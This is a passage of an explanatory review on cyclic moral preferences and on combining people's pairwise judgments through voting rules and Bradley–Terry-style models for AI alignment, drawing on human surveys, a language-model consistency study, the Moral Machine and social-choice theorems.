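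These results conflict less than they seem to. Someone who follows a cyclic rule but often makes mistakes can produce the same percentages as a transitive mixture, so a good fit for the mixture doesn't rule out the cyclic rule. It seems fairly safe to conclude that some people have cyclic preferences when researchers choose the options to produce cycles, but it is much less clear how common this is with moral questions.

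### Measuring the cyclic part

Pass-or-fail tests don't show how much of the data a ranking leaves out. In *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) developed a method, now called HodgeRank, that splits pairwise data into a part that fits a single score for each item and a part made up of cycles, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

In the 75–75–60 example, 75% choose A over B, 75% choose B over C and 40% choose C over A, so the log-odds around the loop are 1.10, 1.10 and −0.41. Log-odds that came from scores would add up to zero, but these add up to 1.79. If each pair has equal weight, the cyclic part on every pair is a third of that total, or about 0.60, the same as the circular term *k* in the model that allows cycles.

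The method compares the two parts by their squares. The squared log-odds sum to 2.58, and the cyclic part accounts for 3 × 0.60², or about 1.07. That is about 42% of the total, even though the majorities form a transitive order.

The table applies the three checks to several sets of percentages.

| A over B | B over C | C over A | Majority cycle? | Can a mixture of rankings produce it? | Cyclic share |
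|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 10% | No | Yes | 0% |
| 75% | 75% | 40% | No | Yes | 42% |
| 65% | 65% | 65% | Yes | Yes | 100% |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | Yes | No | 100% |
| 90% | 90% | 30% | No | No | 40% |

A large cyclic share can arise even when every person ranks the outcomes consistently, so it is not evidence that individuals' judgments are cyclic either. The 75–75–40 row would result if 50% of the population ranked the outcomes ABC, 20% BCA, 20% CAB, 5% ACB and 5% BAC. The cyclic part measures how badly a single set of scores describes the answers, whatever the reason.

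Some of the cyclic part will also be chance. With 100 independent answers per pair, the cyclic part of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.13, so it is clearly more than chance. With 20 answers per pair, the standard error is about 0.29, and the same value is only just distinguishable from noise.

With many outcomes, the location of the cycles also matters. Jiang and colleagues give the example of food critics who can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer anything in the second group to anything in the first. The cycles then occur only among similar items, so the ranking between the groups is reliable even if the rankings within them aren't. A moral survey might similarly find cycles among minor wrongs but none between minor and serious ones.

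Longer cycles can escape notice if the survey leaves out some pairs. Jiang and colleagues show a loop of six items in which every fully compared group of three is consistent, but the whole loop is not. If people had answered every pair decisively, any longer cycle would include three items that form a cycle themselves. Researchers looking for cycles should therefore include comparisons between non-neighbouring items in a long chain, as well as between neighbours.

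### Twenty-eight people

The most direct evidence on moral judgments comes from *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment* (2025), in which Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues tested 28 people individually. Participants compared short descriptions of wrongs, each violating a different moral value, such as fairness, loyalty or physical care. The researchers then checked whether each person's answers fitted a single ranking with a lot of noise, one with very little noise, or a mixture of rankings.

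Everyone's data were consistent with both a single noisy ranking and a mixture. The single-ranking model performed poorly when it allowed very little noise. A direct comparison of the models favoured transitive preferences that vary. People's moral judgments seem to have some order, but the results don't support the idea that each person has a ranking and nearly always follows it.

It is encouraging that all 28 passed, since with seven values only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible sets of answers (0.24%) form a transitive ranking. But a statistical test is easier to pass than this figure suggests, because it only checks whether a person's true percentages could plausibly satisfy the model. And, as Birnbaum objected, percentages that fit a transitive mixture may come from cyclic preferences that cancel out.

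Whether a study finds cycles also depends on the questions it uses. Researchers looking for cycles in choices between gambles usually start with a theory of why preferences might be cyclic, then choose gambles that should produce cycles if the theory is right. Pairing violations of different moral values is a good way to sample ordinary judgments, but it may miss the cases where cycles are most likely.

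### Trading civilians for soldiers

In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) tested consistency over a range of trade-offs. They asked 1,745 people how a country certain to win a war should end it. Bombing civilians would make the enemy surrender sooner and save a larger number of soldiers. Besides the two extremes, people could usually choose a compromise in which some civilians die and some soldiers are saved.

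Each person answered 21 versions with different numbers of soldiers at risk and different numbers saved for each civilian killed. They then answered all 21 again with a different description of who had supported the war or volunteered to fight.

The researchers checked whether each person's 21 choices could all come from one ranking of the possible outcomes, assuming that saving more lives is better. A person would fail this test by refusing to sacrifice one million civilians to save three million soldiers, then agreeing to sacrifice them to save only two million. The formal condition, the generalized axiom of revealed preference, also rules out contradictions that appear only through a chain of several choices.

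Between 71% and 78% of people, depending on the description of the war, never violated the consistency condition. A simulated person answering at random made a median of 61 violations. Simulated people who responded to the numbers as the average participant did, but chose independently each time, still made 45. Anyone who gives the same extreme answer every time passes automatically, so the people who compromised provide a harder test. In the version where neither side was willing, 59% of them made no violations, compared with 39% of simulated people who were consistent except for one random slip.

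People therefore seem able to make consistent moral trade-offs without following a simple rule such as "never kill civilians". Their trade-offs also depended on the description of the two groups. On a scale where 0.5 means that civilians and soldiers count equally, the average weight on civilians was 0.61 when neither group was willing, 0.49 when the civilians had supported the war, and 0.80 when the soldiers had volunteered. A researcher who merged these answers without recording the descriptions could find contradictions that weren't there.

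The experiment involved only two quantities, both numbers of lives, which may be unusually easy to trade against each other. It provides weaker evidence about outcomes that differ in many ways, where people might rely on different considerations for different pairs.

### Averages that create a ranking

Wasson and colleagues used a similar set of moral values to test five language models in early 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They grouped descriptions of wrongs into six levels of severity. At each level, each model compared every pair of seven wrongs, one for each value, and chose the worse of the two. The researchers then repeated each comparison with the descriptions in reverse order. This made 12 sets of 21 comparisons for each model, or 60 sets across all five.

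Estimating how often a person would give each answer requires asking them the same question many times. With a language model, the researchers could read the probabilities of the answers "1" and "2" before the model produced any text.

In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answers fitted a single ranking. Only 8 sets fitted a ranking in which every answer had a probability of at least 90%, and 13 fitted a mixture of rankings. Reversing the order of the two descriptions changed the ranking, or changed which comparisons violated it, in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity level. In one of these, violations of physical care moved from worst to second-least bad.

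The judgments looked much more orderly once the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets. Four of the five models now fitted both a single ranking and a mixture of rankings, and all four put violations of physical care first and violations of loyalty last, an order similar to the one most people gave in the human study. But the averaged structure matched none of the individual sets. Gemini's average fitted a mixture of rankings even though none of its 12 sets did.

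This is because an average of mixtures is always another mixture, so averaging can never make data that pass the mixture test fail it, though it can make failing data pass. With the test based on the more probable answer, averaging can turn a pass into a fail or a fail into a pass. Suppose one set gives probabilities of 0.9 for X over Y, 0.6 for Y over Z and 0.9 for X over Z, while another gives 0.2, 0.9 and 0 for the same pairs. Each set forms a ranking, but their averages, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.45, form a cycle.

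Wasson and colleagues are right to warn against testing only the average, but some averaging may be a sensible correction. Suppose a model consistently values Z above Y and Y above X, with gaps of 0.8 on the log-odds scale, and also favors whichever option comes first by 1. If X is shown before Y and Z, and Y before Z, then X beats Y and Y beats Z by 0.2 each, but Z beats X by 0.6, so the judgments appear to form a cycle. Averaging over the two presentation orders removes the order bias and recovers the ranking Z, Y, X. Averaging over severity levels is harder to defend because it mixes answers about different wrongs. Copying an exam answer and taking a shortcut in a marathon both violate fairness, but a person or a model could reasonably judge one worse than the other.

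The comparison with people also needs care because the tests differed. The human test allowed for errors in estimating people's percentages, while the model test used exact probabilities, so a set could fail because one answer's probability was 49% instead of 51%. The models also answered without reasoning first. The study shows that these models often lacked a stable moral ranking under these conditions, but not that people would have done better on the same test. Wasson and colleagues note that the human study combined responses, so some of the order it found may also come from averaging.

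### A year of agony or an age of mild pain

Researchers usually assume that a cycle, if it isn't disagreement, is some kind of mistake. The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin have argued that it might be correct. Carlson, in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*, quotes an example from Rachels in which one person suffers one of these outcomes:

- A: one year of excruciating agony
- B: 100 years of slightly less intense pain
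- C: 10,000 years of pain slightly less intense than in B

The series continues until Z, which is 10⁵⁰ years of pain slightly less intense than the mild pain in Y. A seems better than B, since a tiny reduction in intensity hardly makes up for another 99 years of pain. For the same reason, B seems better than C, and so on down to Z. If "better than" is transitive, A must then be better than Z. But many people think a year of agony is worse than any amount of mild pain, which would make Z better than A.

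We have to reject a step in the series, the judgment about A and Z, or transitivity. Rachels and Temkin reject transitivity, partly because differences in degree can add up to a difference in kind. The pains in A and B are almost equally intense, so duration determines which is worse, but the pains in A and Z are so different in kind that duration may no longer matter.

The deeper disagreement is over what makes an outcome good. If an outcome's goodness depends only on its own features, each outcome has a fixed place in an order, and transitivity follows. Temkin proposes an "essentially comparative" view instead, on which the considerations that matter can depend on what the outcome is compared with. In *Reply to Horta*, Temkin accepts that if one outcome is better than another, the second can't also be better than the first. On Temkin's view, each pairwise answer can be definite even though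 the answers don't form a ranking.

*Defending transitivity against zeno's paradox* (2003) argues that preferences of the kind Rachels and Temkin describe need not be intransitive, and compares their argument to Zeno's paradox of Achilles and the tortoise. Suppose, for example, that the badness of a pain is its intensity times *t*/(*t* + 1), where *t* is its length in years. A year of agony with intensity 10 then has a badness of 5. A pain's badness never exceeds its intensity, however long it lasts, so mild pain with intensity 1 is never as bad as the year of agony. Yet for any pain, there is a slightly weaker one that would be worse if it lasted long enough. The reductions in intensity have to keep shrinking, so the series never reaches mild pain.

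This shows that "some slightly weaker, longer pain is always worse" is compatible with a ranking. But Rachels's series has only 26 outcomes and does reach mild pain. If its intensities fall in equal steps from 10 to 1, the formula makes B worse than A but C less bad than B. Anyone who accepts the formula must reject Rachels's claim about B and C, which many people find hard to do.

*Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example* argues that when two options are similar in one respect, people may ignore that respect and decide by another. Someone comparing A with B would then overlook the small drop in intensity, even though 25 such drops lead from agony to mild pain. This is the same mechanism as Tversky's threshold rule. It would explain why the intuitions form a cycle, but it would not make the cycle correct.

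A threshold rule doesn't fully explain cyclic preferences, though. For about 20% of the people in their reanalysis, Ranyard and colleagues found better support for a model in which people weigh every difference. Those people were choosing between gambles, not pains, but the result shows that cycles can arise even when people don't ignore any differences. Even if a threshold rule does explain the intuitions about pain, we still need to know which of them to give up.

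Another reply is that some of the neighbouring outcomes have no definite order. Handfield (2013), in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, suggests that people may regard some options as incommensurate in value and reasonably stick with what they already have. A person who starts with B and declines to exchange it for C may seem to prefer B when they only lack a good enough reason to switch. A survey could test this by letting people say they can't decide and by varying the starting outcome. Handfield also argues that giving up transitivity would probably lead to scepticism about practical reasoning, which is a reason to look for other solutions.

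A familiar worry is that a person with cyclic preferences could pay to exchange A for Z, then pay a little more for each step back from Z to A, and end up with the original outcome and less money. This shows that acting on every judgment in a cycle can be costly, but not which judgment is false.

### Error or content

The blog post *Intransitivity Is Invisible* argues that moral intuitions are so noisy that we could never detect real intransitivity through them. It reasons that most of our judgments are transitive and errors would produce about as many cycles as we see, so the best guess about any cycle is that somebody made a mistake. The post gives no measured error rates, but researchers could measure them by asking people the same questions again. If 95% of people said that A is better than B, gave the same answer a week later, and were equally consistent about every other pair in the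 cycle, random error would be a poor explanation. A bias that most people share could still be the cause, and repeating the questions would not reveal it.

Someone who regards a cycle as an error can reasonably fit scores to smooth it out, but it is hard to know which answer to overrule. The Bradley–Terry model's scores depart most from the answers on the pairs that people judged least often, whether or not those judgments are mistaken. A researcher who suspects that people ignore small differences in intensity would do better to show them the whole series from A to Z and ask whether they want to change any of their answers.

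On Temkin's view, the same scores lose part of what people correctly believe. A gets a single score for both its comparison with B, where duration matters most, and its comparison with Z, where intensity matters most. Keeping the pairwise answers avoids this loss, but it doesn't tell a program which of the 26 outcomes to choose. *Betterness, Spectrum Cases and the Challenge to Transitivity in Axiology* points out that there are several ways to pick the best option in such a series, and that they don't depend on accepting or rejecting transitivity. People who think the cycle is an error and people who think it is correct could therefore agree on which outcome to choose while disagreeing about whether the remaining outcomes have an order.

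## Combining many people's judgments: which collective rankings the counts determine

Even if each person has a consistent ranking, majority preferences can form a cycle, so a researcher who wants one ranking for the whole crowd needs a rule for combining the answers. Some rules use only the counts for each pair of outcomes. Others depend on information that pooling discards and that more pooled answers can't recover.

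### Building a ranking one pair at a time

The simplest plan is to build a comparator for the group. For any two outcomes, it would look at how each person compares them and return the better one for everybody. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no such procedure works in general. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, he asked for five things:

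- The procedure works whatever rankings people have.
- It always produces an order, perhaps with ties.
- If everyone prefers A to B, the group ranks A above B.
- The group's verdict on A and B depends only on how each person compares A with B. This condition is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single person's strict preferences always prevail.

With three or more outcomes, no procedure meets all five conditions. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a similar theorem holds for procedures that only have to pick a winner.

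Majority voting fails the second condition because it can produce a cycle. Ranking by Borda score always produces an order but fails the fourth. Suppose three people rank three outcomes ABC, BCA and CAB. If each outcome gets two points for a first place and one for a second, all three tie on 3 points. If the same people change their rankings to BAC, CAB and BCA, each of them still compares A with C as before, but C now has 3 points and A has 2. The group now ranks C above A only because people moved B in their rankings.

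The Bradley–Terry model also violates independence, because it uses answers about some pairs as evidence about others. This is reasonable when the data are sparse, but a researcher can then reverse the order of two outcomes by adding a third to the survey. Maskin (2024), in *A Resolution of the Arrow Impossibility Theorem*, argues that the independence condition is unjustifiably strong and that the impossibility disappears under a suitably weaker version. Anyone who ranks outcomes by fitted scores has to accept some weakening of the condition.

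Arrow's theorem concerns procedures that must handle every possible combination of preferences, so a particular crowd can still have a sensible ranking. If a survey's majorities happen to form an order, a researcher can report it. Majority cycles can't occur if an odd number of people disagree about only one thing, such as how much priority the young should get, and each prefers policies closer to their own ideal. The theorem also assumes that people supply only rankings, with no information about how strongly they feel.

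### Any pattern of majorities is possible

*What majority decisions are possible* describes a 1953 theorem by McGarvey. For any choice of a winner in each pair of outcomes, some set of voters with consistent rankings produces exactly those majority results. No pattern of majority wins is therefore too strange to come from people with consistent rankings.

The proof adds two voters for each pair of options. To make A beat B, one voter ranks A first, B second and the rest in any order. The other ranks the rest first, in the reverse order, followed by A and then B. Both prefer A to B, and they cancel out on every other pair, so together the added voters produce the required pattern. Eight kidney profiles have 28 pairs, so 56 voters are enough to produce any pattern of wins among them.

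So the directions of the majorities alone can never show that any individual has cyclic preferences. Brandt, Harrenstein and colleagues point out in *It Only Takes a Few* that the number of voters needed to produce every pattern grows almost in proportion to the number of outcomes. A small group may therefore have too few voters to produce every pattern, though a crowd of thousands has enough.

McGarvey's theorem covers which option wins each pair, not the size of the majorities. In the kidney construction, every winner gets 29 votes and every loser 27. Three 70% majorities still can't form a cycle if each person's ranking is consistent. The theorem also doesn't show that cycles are likely, only that a suitable electorate exists.

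### What information each voting rule uses

In 1977 Peter Fishburn sorted voting rules into three classes by the information they require (summarised in Endriss, 2024, *Voting Rules*). C1 rules use only the direction of each pairwise majority. C2 rules also need its size, and C3 contains all other rules.

Copeland's rule, which counts how many rivals each outcome beats, is in C1. Several well-known rules are in C2:

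- Borda chooses the outcome with the highest average share of wins.
- Kemeny chooses the ranking that agrees with as many individual answers as possible.
- Minimax chooses the outcome whose worst defeat is smallest.
- Maximal lotteries choose at random, with probabilities set so that no other outcome would beat the draw on average.

The table compares them on two crowds. In the first, 60% of people rank the outcomes ABC and 40% rank them BCA, so A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, and everyone prefers B to C. In the second, 65% choose A over B, 60% choose B over C and 55% choose C over A.

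| Rule | First crowd | Second crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | A | Three-way tie |
| Borda | B | A |
| Kemeny | A | A |
| Minimax | A | A |
| Maximal lotteries | A for certain | A with chance 1/3, B 1/6, C 1/2 |

The pairwise counts determine every entry in this table, but not which row to use. In the first crowd, A beats each rival by a clear majority, yet Borda chooses B because B wins 70% of its comparisons and A only 60%. If each pair gets the same number of answers, a Bradley–Terry model also puts B first. Fitting that model therefore means taking a side in an old dispute about voting, even for someone who thinks they are only doing statistics.

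The most familiar voting methods are in C3 because they use people's first choices, which can't be worked out from the counts for each pair. Plurality voting elects the outcome that most people rank first. Instant-runoff voting repeatedly removes the outcome with the fewest first places and transfers its votes to those voters' next choices. *Metric Distortion of Social Choice Rules* (2016) gives another example, randomised dictatorship, which picks a random voter and chooses that person's favourite.

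C3 rules are less demanding than their name suggests. Plurality, for example, needs only each person's top choice, but pooled comparisons can't always supply it.

### Two populations with the same counts

Suppose half of one population ranks three outcomes ABC and the other half ranks them CBA. In another population, half ranks them BAC and the other half ranks them CAB.

| | First population | Second population |
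|---|---|---|
| Rankings | ABC, CBA | BAC, CAB |
| A over B | 50% | 50% |
| B over C | 50% | 50% |
| A over C | 50% | 50% |
| Nobody's last choice | B | A |
| Nobody's first choice | B | A |

Every pair splits evenly in both populations, so a rule that uses only the pairwise counts must give the same answer for both. A rule that picks an outcome nobody considers worst should choose B in the first population and A in the second. Instant-runoff voting should remove B first in one and A first in the other. No rule based on the counts can do either, even with unlimited data.

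The counts determine an outcome's average position, but not how widely people's rankings of it vary. B's average position is second in both populations, but everyone in the first puts it second, while half of the second put it first and half put it last. If these were plans for sharing out a scarce drug, B would be a compromise in the first population and would tie with C as the most divisive plan in the second.

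The counts still limit how many people can rank each option first. If 80% of people prefer A to B and 80% prefer A to C, at most 40% prefer B or C to A, so at least 60% rank A first and A wins a plurality vote. In the two populations above, the counts allow A's share of first places to be anything from 0 to 50%. Researchers can calculate these limits before deciding whether they need better data.

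Recording each person's answers to all three pairs reveals the share of the population with each ranking. Someone who chooses A over B, B over C and A over C, for example, has the ranking ABC. Two answers per person are enough if the two pairs share an option, everyone's answers are consistent and researchers assign the questions at random. Someone who chooses B over A and A over C must have the ranking BAC, so asking people to compare A with both B and C reveals the shares of the two rankings with A in the middle. Researchers can find the shares of all six rankings by asking a third of the sample to compare A with the other two options, a third to do the same for B, and a third for C.

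Freedman and colleagues' kidney survey collected this information, but merging the answers discarded it. Moral Machine visitors judged different groups of people in almost every question, so linking a visitor's answers doesn't show how that visitor would rank any particular set of outcomes. To recover that ranking, researchers have to predict answers the visitor never gave.

### Eighteen million comparisons and one set of weights

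Noothigattu and colleagues made the first large attempt to combine many people's judgments about moral choices. They wanted a car with failed brakes to do what its voters would have chosen, but only when no technical or legal way of avoiding the choice remained. Their system has four steps.

1. Collect comparisons. They used the 18.25 million from the Moral Machine.
2. Learn each voter's weights on the 23 features. The chance that the voter chooses one outcome over another depends on the difference in their weighted scores, with noise as in Thurstone's model.
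3. Average the 1.3 million sets of weights into one. A car has a split second to decide, which is too little time to consult a million models.
4. When a dilemma arises, score the available outcomes with the average weights and choose the highest.

The researchers prove that nearly any voting rule will work for the fourth step. Their theorem covers rules that treat all voters alike, treat all outcomes alike and never penalise an outcome for gaining support. Under the averaged model, every such rule, including plurality, Borda and Copeland, ranks the highest-scoring outcome first or tied for first.

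This makes the system fast and keeps its choices stable, because removing an option the car would not have chosen never changes its decision. Borda lacks this property when applied to people's own rankings. If one voter ranks five options *x*, *u*, *v*, *y*, *w* and another ranks them *y*, *w*, *x*, *u*, *v*, then *x* wins, but *y* wins if *u* and *v* are removed.

However, the theorem applies after the third step has replaced the voters' disagreement with a single set of scores plus noise, so it doesn't settle the dispute between voting rules for the original voters. Such a model has no majority cycles. The important decision is how to average the voters, and averaging their weights can overrule most of them. Suppose outcome A scores 1 point higher than B for each of two voters and 3 points lower for a third. The first two would each choose A about 84% of the time and the third almost never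 would, so A gets 56% of the expected votes. But the average difference is −1/3, so the system chooses B.

The third voter has more influence because the model predicts that voter's answers more confidently, which doesn't necessarily mean that the voter cares more. The problem is worse with so few answers per voter, because whenever some set of weights reproduces all of a voter's answers, doubling every weight fits even better. The size of the weights then depends on when the fitting program stops or what penalty someone adds.

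Noothigattu and colleagues tested the third step on 3,000 simulated dilemmas. They sampled rankings from the individual models, found the Borda winner and compared it with the averaged model's choice. The two matched in 98.2% of dilemmas with two options and 95.1% with ten. This suggests the problem in the three-voter example rarely changes the result for these models.

But both sides of the comparison come from the learned models, so the test can't show whether those models represent the people. The researchers say they couldn't test the learning step on the Moral Machine data as they had on simulated voters, because nobody knows what the 1.3 million voters would collectively choose. One can test part of that step by hiding some of a voter's answers and predicting them. The researchers cite later work by Kim and colleagues that improved such predictions by assuming the voters' weights come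 from a common distribution, so each voter's model also learns from everyone else's answers.

Some of the same researchers collected better data in a smaller project with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, to build a system for deciding which organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, many of whom answered up to 100 questions. The models predicted the voters' comparisons with roughly 90% accuracy. This is a much better basis for letting a model vote on someone's behalf, although it doesn't determine how the votes should be counted.

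### A unanimous judgment that the fit reverses

If collective rankings can't have every desirable property, they should at least have a few basic ones. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) checks two requirements, or *axioms*, for models that score outcomes by adding up weighted features. Pareto optimality requires the model to rank one outcome above another if everyone prefers it. Pairwise majority consistency requires that if the majority preferences between pairs of outcomes form an order, and some set of weights can produce that order, the model returns it.

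They prove that the Bradley–Terry model fails both requirements when its scores must be weighted sums of features. So does a broad family of other methods that minimise a convex penalty for disagreeing with people's answers. A simplified version of their proof shows how. Suppose four health plans differ in how much priority they give the young and how many people they treat, both measured relative to plan C in arbitrary units.

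| Plan | Priority for the young | People treated |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| D | −0.01 | 0.005 |

Three-quarters of people give priority for the young a weight of 1 and the number treated a weight of 3, so they rank the plans A, B, D, C. The other quarter dislike priority for the young (weight −1) and ignore the number treated (weight 0). They rank the plans D, C, B, A, so everyone prefers D to C.

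If everyone answers every question, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the features weights of about 0.56 and 0.28. D then scores slightly below C, even though every voter prefers D to C. The fit also fails to reproduce the majority's order, which weights of 1 and 3 would produce. The fitted weights mainly reflect the comparisons that involve A and B. C and D are so similar that any moderate weights predict a nearly even split between them, so getting their order right barely improves the fit.

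This error can't occur if each outcome has its own free score and people judge every pair equally often, because D wins more comparisons than C. The second requirement still fails in that case, as the 60–40 crowd showed. Ge and colleagues' proof uses nearly identical outcomes, so it doesn't show how often a fitted model would contradict a unanimous judgment in practice. They describe their results as theoretical and don't claim to outperform existing methods.

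Ge and colleagues show that fitting feature weights using only the direction of each majority can meet the majority requirement, but that every rule that derives feature weights from these directions alone will sometimes overrule a unanimous preference.

They propose a rule that meets both requirements. It chooses only from rankings that some set of weights can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Of the outcomes that can come first in such a ranking, it puts first the one with the most majority wins, then fills second place in the same way, and so on. Pooled comparisons are enough to compute the rule, since it uses only the majority directions and a list of unanimous pairs. With real answers, though, the protection for unanimous judgments is fragile, because one careless click among a thousand means that a pair is no longer unanimous.

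Later work looks for more practical methods. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents an algorithm that breaks the two requirements less often than the linear Bradley–Terry model. It can also be used when majority preferences form cycles or when people have judged only some pairs. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) observes that most research connecting AI alignment with social choice still treats outcomes as unstructured items.

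### Sharing out a series of decisions

A system that makes many decisions can also divide them among groups of voters. If the same 51% of people agree on every question, majority voting gives them every decision. Chandak and colleagues study rules under which 40% of voters, if they always agree, should get their way in about 40% of decisions.

Proportional approval voting chooses the set of decisions with the highest total score. Each person adds 1 to a set's score for the first decision in it that they approve of, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on. If 60 people always want one thing and 40 always want another, the larger group gets its way on six of ten decisions and the smaller group on four.

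Of the three recommended rules, proportional approval voting gives the strongest guarantees, but it requires every case to be known in advance. Sequential Phragmén decides one case at a time, as a self-driving car would have to. It ensures that at least one member of any large enough group approves of the outcome in a fair share of cases, though it may be a different member each time.

These rules require data on who agrees with whom across decisions. Suppose majority voting settles ten decisions, each by 60 to 40. If the same people win every time, the rest never get their way. If a different mix of people wins each time, everyone could get their way in six of the ten. The counts are the same in both cases, so they don't show whether there is an imbalance to correct.

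Chandak and colleagues tested the rules on the Moral Machine, using models of 197 countries as the voters. In each of 100 rounds, every country's model picked its favourite from 100 options. The researchers selected options that would create disagreement, because random ones produced very similar preferences. They also trained a single model on equal amounts of data from every country, and it chose the most popular option in 84% of rounds. The proportional rules satisfied the countries much more equally. Pooling the data evenly therefore didn't produce anything close to a proportional compromise, at least in these unusually divisive cases.

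Proportional rules make sense for food donations, where a charity that misses out this week can receive food next week. They are harder to defend for deciding whom a failing car hits. Two identical accidents could have different victims because it was another group's turn to decide, and the people who die don't benefit from later decisions.

### Asking what society could accept

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask which outcomes a society should consent to at all, rather than how to rank them. They give three reasons to exclude an outcome: too few people accept it, it imposes a disproportionate burden on a minority, or a clearly better outcome exists.

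Their main proposal, the approval-weighted veto core, combines the first two reasons. A group can block an option if none of its members accept it and

(size of the group) / (number of people who accept the option) > 1 − (share of options that the whole group prefers to it).

Suppose 60 people accept an option, while 20 others reject it and all prefer the same seven of the ten options to it. The left side is 20/60, or 0.33, and the right side is 0.30, so the group of 20 can block the option. If they agreed on only six better options, the right side would be 0.40 and they couldn't block it. An option that fewer than half of the people accept is always blocked. To include the third reason, the researchers apply a further test to the remaining options, based on majority comparisons.

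Dong and colleagues tried several rules on 60 sets of 100 kidney recipients, using the feature weights of 301 people. In 37 of the sets, a simple majority threshold allowed at least one recipient whom a minority could have blocked under a proportional veto. In a typical set, a veto rule without a majority requirement allowed a recipient whom only 8% of people accepted. The approval-weighted rule avoided both problems in all 60 sets.

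All of this requires each person to give every option a value and say which options they accept. Pairwise answers don't provide this because they have no zero point separating acceptable options from unacceptable ones. In the kidney test, a recipient counted as accepted if the person's weighted score for that recipient was positive. The Moral Machine website never asked its visitors which outcomes they could accept, so for a similar test the researchers generated the acceptances from the voters' learned weights, either by accepting each voter's highest-scoring policies or by checking how well a policy agreed with the voter on a sample of dilemmas.

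## Strength of preference and minorities: why one set of counts fits different populations

A program can give the majority's answer to every question and still do more harm than good if the majority barely cares about the answers and the minority cares a great deal. Whether this happens depends on *preference strength*, or how much better one outcome is for a person than another. Pooled comparisons contain very little information about preference strength.

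### Seventy who care a little, thirty who care a lot

Suppose 70% of people prefer outcome X to outcome Y by 1 point, and the other 30% prefer Y by 4 points. Everyone answers as the Bradley–Terry model describes, so someone with a gap of 1 picks their preferred outcome 73.1% of the time and someone with a gap of 4 picks it 98.2% of the time. The share of answers that favour X is

0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 0.517.

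A researcher who fits one pair of scores to all the answers gets a gap of ln(0.517/0.483), or about 0.07, in favour of X. But the average of the individual gaps is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, which favours Y.

More answers to this question would not reveal the mistake, because very different populations produce the same split.

| | First population | Second population | Third population |
|---|---|---|---|
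| Prefer X | 70%, by 1 | 100%, by 0.07 | 30%, by 4 |
| Prefer Y | 30%, by 4 | Nobody | 70%, by 0.763 |
| Answers favouring X | 51.7% | 51.7% | 51.7% |
| Average gap | −0.5 (favours Y) | +0.07 (favours X) | +0.67 (favours X) |

The pooled answers therefore don't determine which outcome is better on average. They don't even determine which one most people prefer, since the third population has a 70% majority for Y.

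Strong preferences affect the count only by making people's answers more reliable. If the minority's gap rose from 4 to 40, the average gap would fall to −11.3, but X's share of the answers would fall only from 51.7% to 51.2%, because someone who already picks Y 98% of the time can't pick it much more often. If everyone always picked the outcome they preferred, X would get 70% of the answers however much was at stake for the minority.

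The error comes from the spread in people's gaps. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) credits Shirali and colleagues (2025) with showing that pooling introduces a variance term that reflects this spread. A rough calculation shows how large such a term can be. If everyone had the average gap of −0.5, X would get 37.8% of the answers. The gaps in the first population have a variance of 5.25, and the standard correction (half the variance times the curvature of the Bradley–Terry formula) adds 15 points, giving 52.9%, close to the true 51.7%.

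### Percentiles instead of amounts

Asking about more pairs helps, but not enough. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that for any procedure that learns scores from pooled comparisons, there is some population whose average values it fails to order correctly, even with unlimited answers about every pair.

They also show that if every pair is equally likely to come up, the Bradley–Terry fit instead ranks outcomes by Borda score, which amounts to their average percentile in people's own lists. Suppose one person thinks nine plans are fine and the tenth is a catastrophe, while another thinks all ten are about equally good. Each person's last choice gets the same percentile, so the fit gives their objections equal weight.

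One of the paper's examples is a chatbot that helps students apply to college. The company trains it on comparisons made by its customers, most of whom have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, US government aid for low-income students. Suppose 80% of students lose 1 point by reading about the grant and 20% gain 10 points. Including the information is worth 1.2 points per student on average, but it loses the vote by 80 to 20.

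The fit can rank options differently from their average values even when the majority agrees with the average on every pair. In the 60–40 crowd used to compare voting rules, most people prefer A to both B and C, but the fit puts B first. If the 60% value A, B and C at 10, 1 and 0, and the 40% value them at 0, 2 and 1, the averages are 6, 1.4 and 0.4, in the same order as the majority's preferences.

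Siththaranjan and colleagues find conditions under which the fit ranks outcomes in the order of their averages. People's departures from the average must be independent across outcomes and follow the same distribution for every outcome, with a mild restriction on its shape. The gaps between any two outcomes are then spread symmetrically around their average, which rules out a large group with a weak preference opposing a small group with a strong one. These conditions might roughly hold for minor disagreements about similar outcomes. They are unlikely to hold when one outcome falls heavily on a particular group, which is when the average matters most.

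They partly remedy this by giving each outcome a range of possible values instead of a single score. One version is Thurstone's model with a separate amount of noise for each outcome. They tested the method on comparisons of chatbot replies, half of which people had judged for helpfulness and half for harmlessness, without labeling which was which in the model's data. The estimated share of variation in value due to the reply itself was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. The lower combined figure shows that the model detected the conflict between the two standards.

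An ordinary scoring model trained on the combined data gave the harmful reply a higher score for 25% of prompts written to trick a chatbot into giving one. Using the bottom of each reply's range in another version of the method reduced this to 13%, with a small loss of accuracy on helpfulness. But the width of a range depends on assumptions about its shape, and for a single pair like X and Y, this method can't tell the three populations apart either.

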